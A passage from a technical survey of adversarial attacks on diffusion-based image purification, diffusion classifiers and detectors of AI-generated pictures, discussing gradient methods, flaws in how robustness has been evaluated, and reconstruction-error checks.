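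A proper white-box attack must follow the gradient back through every denoising step, and storing all the intermediate calculations takes more memory than most machines have. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards, but this gradient is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, removed the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, computed the gradient of this shorter process directly, and averaged it over 20 random runs. In their tests, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% against attacks using the adjoint method and 46.8% against attacks using theirs.

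They also tested GDMP, a related defence that keeps comparing the picture with the original input as it removes the noise. Its accuracy fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%. Keeping the copy close to the input should help a reconstruction check accept genuine photographs, but it may also help an attacker's changes survive. GDMP differs from DiffPure in other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence for this.

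Kang and colleagues computed the gradient of the whole process by storing only the picture at each step and recalculating everything else as needed. They also added a term to the attack that pushes each picture in the denoising stage away from the noisy picture at the corresponding step, which makes the copy go wrong early. DiffPure's accuracy fell to 46.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.1% on ImageNet. The extra term probably increases the reconstruction error, because it drives the copy away from the input, so a gate might have caught some of these attacks. An attacker facing a gate would have to drop the term or reverse it.

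Even these tests had faults. *ADBM* (2024) argues that Lee and Kim's method doesn't compute the full gradient and that other researchers used too few attack steps or too few random runs. Kassis and colleagues found errors in every earlier program that was supposed to compute exact gradients. In one, a software library rounded the step times, so the program computed the gradient at slightly different times from those the defence had used.

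The larger problem was how tests counted successful attacks. DiffPure adds random noise, so it can label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Most tests ran it once on each finished attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that this understates the danger when an attacker can submit the same picture again. If each run has a 10% chance of error, an attacker with ten tries succeeds 65% of the time. Kassis and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if any of ten runs gave a wrong label. They also tested a stronger defence, which makes ten copies of the picture and returns the most common label.

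| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8/255) | How the test counts errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack by Nie and colleagues | One copy | 70.6% |
| Shorter process, by Lee and Kim | One copy | 46.8% |
| Full process, by Kang and colleagues | One copy | 46.9% |
| Corrected gradient, by Kassis and colleagues | One copy | 48.1% |
| The same | Any error in ten copies | 17.2% |
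| The same | Majority of ten copies | 39.5% |

Attacks with better gradients reduced the original accuracy by about a third, and accounting for repeated attempts removed most of what remained. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, accuracy was between 12.1% and 21.1% when a single error in the repeated attempts counted as a failure. Differences of a percentage point or two mean little because the classifiers differ in size and some tests used only 256 pictures.

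A gate that compares the image with a random copy would have the same problem. If a fooling image passes one time in ten, the attacker can keep submitting it until it passes. The defender should average the error over many copies before comparing it with the tolerance, and should set the tolerance using errors averaged over the same number of copies.

Taking the majority label did not help against smoother changes. Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that alters neighbouring pixels together, and limited the change by LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance, instead of by the largest change to any pixel. With a majority vote, accuracy was at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10, even with 128 copies, and at most 0.4% on ImageNet. These attacks don't obey the 8/255 limit, so the figures don't belong in the table. They are still consistent with the earlier calculation, because noise that is independent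 at every pixel largely cancels out over a wide area, while a smooth change adds up.

Kassis and colleagues argue that these attacks mislead the denoising network as well as the classifier. The network's weights stay fixed, but the attacker's picture determines what the network computes at every step and can steer it towards copies that the classifier gets wrong. They present this as a theorem, but it doesn't establish how far an attacker can steer the network, so the measured accuracies are better evidence. With the ideal formula, copying an attacked photograph would be far more likely to produce the original than a real photograph of another class, which is usually much farther away. Real networks evidently fall short. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise reports that purification mostly smooths an attacker's changes and rarely restores the original.

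None of this shows that a diffusion model will output unrecognisable images. The misclassified copies may still look like the original photographs and lie close to them, in which case premise 1 holds and the classifier is the weak point. The existing evidence is a poor test of purification, and researchers are still correcting the evaluation methods. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) combines exact gradients with a score based on the average over many random runs.

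### Searching for the starting noise

*DiffDefense* (Silva, Seidenari and Del Bimbo, 2023) uses a diffusion model much as Defense-GAN uses a GAN. It generates an image from random noise, then adjusts the noise to reduce the squared difference between the image and the input. Five rounds of adjustment from each of five starting points were enough for digits. Reconstructing one digit took 0.28 seconds, compared with 0.68 for Defense-GAN with 200 rounds and ten starting points. Under a one-step attack, the classifier correctly labelled 90.0% of DiffDefense's reconstructions and 91.6% of Defense-GAN's.

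The reconstruction error separated attacked digits from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.99 and 1 for five kinds of attack, where 0.5 is guessing. However, the gradient attacks could change every pixel by up to 0.3, which can move a digit a distance of 8.4, so a model of clean digits should copy the attacked image badly. These results leave out DeepFool and Elastic Net, which look for the smallest change that fools the classifier and are presumably harder to detect. The tests covered only MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters.

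None of the reported attacks tried to lower the reconstruction error. Qin and colleagues did so to get past checks that had caught every altered digit. A joint attack on DiffDefense could search over the starting noise, as the defender does, for a picture that the classifier labels a 3 with high confidence. Each denoising step adds fresh noise, so the defender might not reconstruct even the model's own output exactly. The attacker would have to average over many runs and look for a picture that the system reconstructs well nearly every time.

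To support the claim that DiffDefense rejects fooling images, an experiment would have to run that search at a fixed false rejection rate and show people the pictures that pass. The published AUROC can't predict the result, because nobody searched for such pictures.

### Letting the denoising error choose the class

A diffusion model can also replace the classifier if its network accepts a class label as an extra input. The system adds noise to the picture, uses the network to predict that noise given the label "cat", and repeats this for every other class. It returns the class with the lowest squared error, averaged over many random draws and noise levels. This method resembles analysis by synthesis, which gave each digit its own model, but it has no latent code to search for.

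The averaging takes a lot of computation. With 100 draws of noise per class, the network has to run 1,000 times for ten classes and 100,000 times for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The number of draws can't be cut much, because the class makes little difference to the prediction. As in the models that Fetaya and colleagues studied, most of the error comes from detail unrelated to the class. Using the same noise for every class removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

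One advantage of averaging over noise is that the result can change only gradually as the input changes. Randomised smoothing uses this to prove that no change below some L2 distance can alter a label. Kassis and colleagues note that such proofs for diffusion purification cover only small distances and need thousands of random samples per input. The proofs also don't protect against fooling images, because they only guarantee that images close to a given picture get the same label as that picture. If the system labels some static a lion, the proof may guarantee that it gives all nearby static the same label.

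Like analysis by synthesis, this kind of classifier needs an absolute limit to reject anything. A limit on the denoising error should reject static, because the network can't separate the noise in the picture from the noise the system added. A blank image would get a very low error, for the same reason that the model copies it well. An attacker could therefore start with a blank or smooth image and look for a faint pattern that gives one class a clear advantage. This would be a much harder test than static, and accuracy on attacked photographs doesn't show whether the classifier would pass it.

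### Attacks on detectors of generated pictures

The two 2026 studies of detectors that recognise AI-generated pictures attack reconstruction error more directly. Besides AEROBLADE, which uses only an autoencoder and no diffusion steps, Jiang and colleagues' April study covered two detectors:

- DIRE runs the deterministic diffusion process backwards and forwards, and a trained classifier reads the difference at each pixel.
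- LaRE² adds noise to a compressed version of the picture and measures how badly the network predicts it. A trained classifier then uses that error.

The attack brought all three detectors' accuracy to nearly 0%, but random noise of the same maximum size did much less harm. On pictures from the generator FLUX, DIRE kept about 85% accuracy with the noise added, and LaRE² kept about 75%. The damage therefore came more from the direction of the change than from its size. For DIRE, an attack typically changed the pattern of errors by about 90% of its original magnitude.

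Purifying the pictures first did not protect the detectors. Even without an attack, it cut their accuracy to between 51.1% and 62.8%, because it removed the small differences they rely on. DIRE trained on attacked pictures had at most 3.4% accuracy under attack, while LaRE² trained the same way reached 90.3% on FLUX pictures and between 23.1% and 38.5% on the others.

The attack on AEROBLADE lowered the error of real photographs and raised the error of generated pictures. Jiang and colleagues point out that an error can't fall below zero but can rise without a fixed limit, which explains why the relative changes were much larger for generated pictures. DIRE and LaRE² are harder to interpret because their classifiers use the pattern of errors, so we can't tell from a changed verdict whether the total error rose or fell.

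In the August study, Demchenko and colleagues only raised the reconstruction error. They altered 300 generated pictures from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and left 100 real photographs unchanged for comparison. They attacked AEROBLADE and two refinements of it, HFI and RDD, which correct for plain pictures being easy to reconstruct. Changes of 3/255 or 4/255 generally lowered the AUROC to 0.5 or below, so the detectors did no better than guessing.

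The stronger version of Demchenko and colleagues' attack directly increased the LPIPS distance between the picture and its copy, but it also altered the picture more visibly. A version that increased the squared pixel error worked considerably less well. The detectors still measured LPIPS, though, so this doesn't show that a check based on pixel distance would be safer. An attacker could reverse either version to lower the error, but Demchenko and colleagues did not try this.

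Together, the studies show that a barely noticeable change to a picture can change the reconstruction error a lot relative to its usual size. An encoder or a diffusion process can turn a small change in the picture into a large change in the copy, and the error then changes by more than the picture did. A search for the closest possible copy doesn't have this weakness, because the lowest error it could find never changes by more than the picture does.

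But getting an image of static past a reconstruction check is much harder than lowering the error of a photograph, which the model already reproduces almost correctly. The attacker has to make the model output an unrecognisable picture, and neither study tested such an attack.

Jiang and colleagues fed pure noise to the detectors while investigating another question. AEROBLADE classified all of it as real with each of the four generators, which means the autoencoders reconstructed it badly. A reconstruction check using the same error and threshold would have rejected all of these images. When trained on images from one of the generators, DIRE classified all the noise as generated. This is weak evidence of a low reconstruction error, because its classifier had not been trained on error patterns like these.

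That test used random noise, which an attacker would modify. One simple approach would be to pass noise through the autoencoder repeatedly until the image stops changing. If it does stop, the image has almost no reconstruction error, and the attacker could then alter it to raise the classifier's confidence while keeping the error low. The final image might be a recognisable photograph, a blank, or an unidentifiable texture, and only the last two would count against the check.
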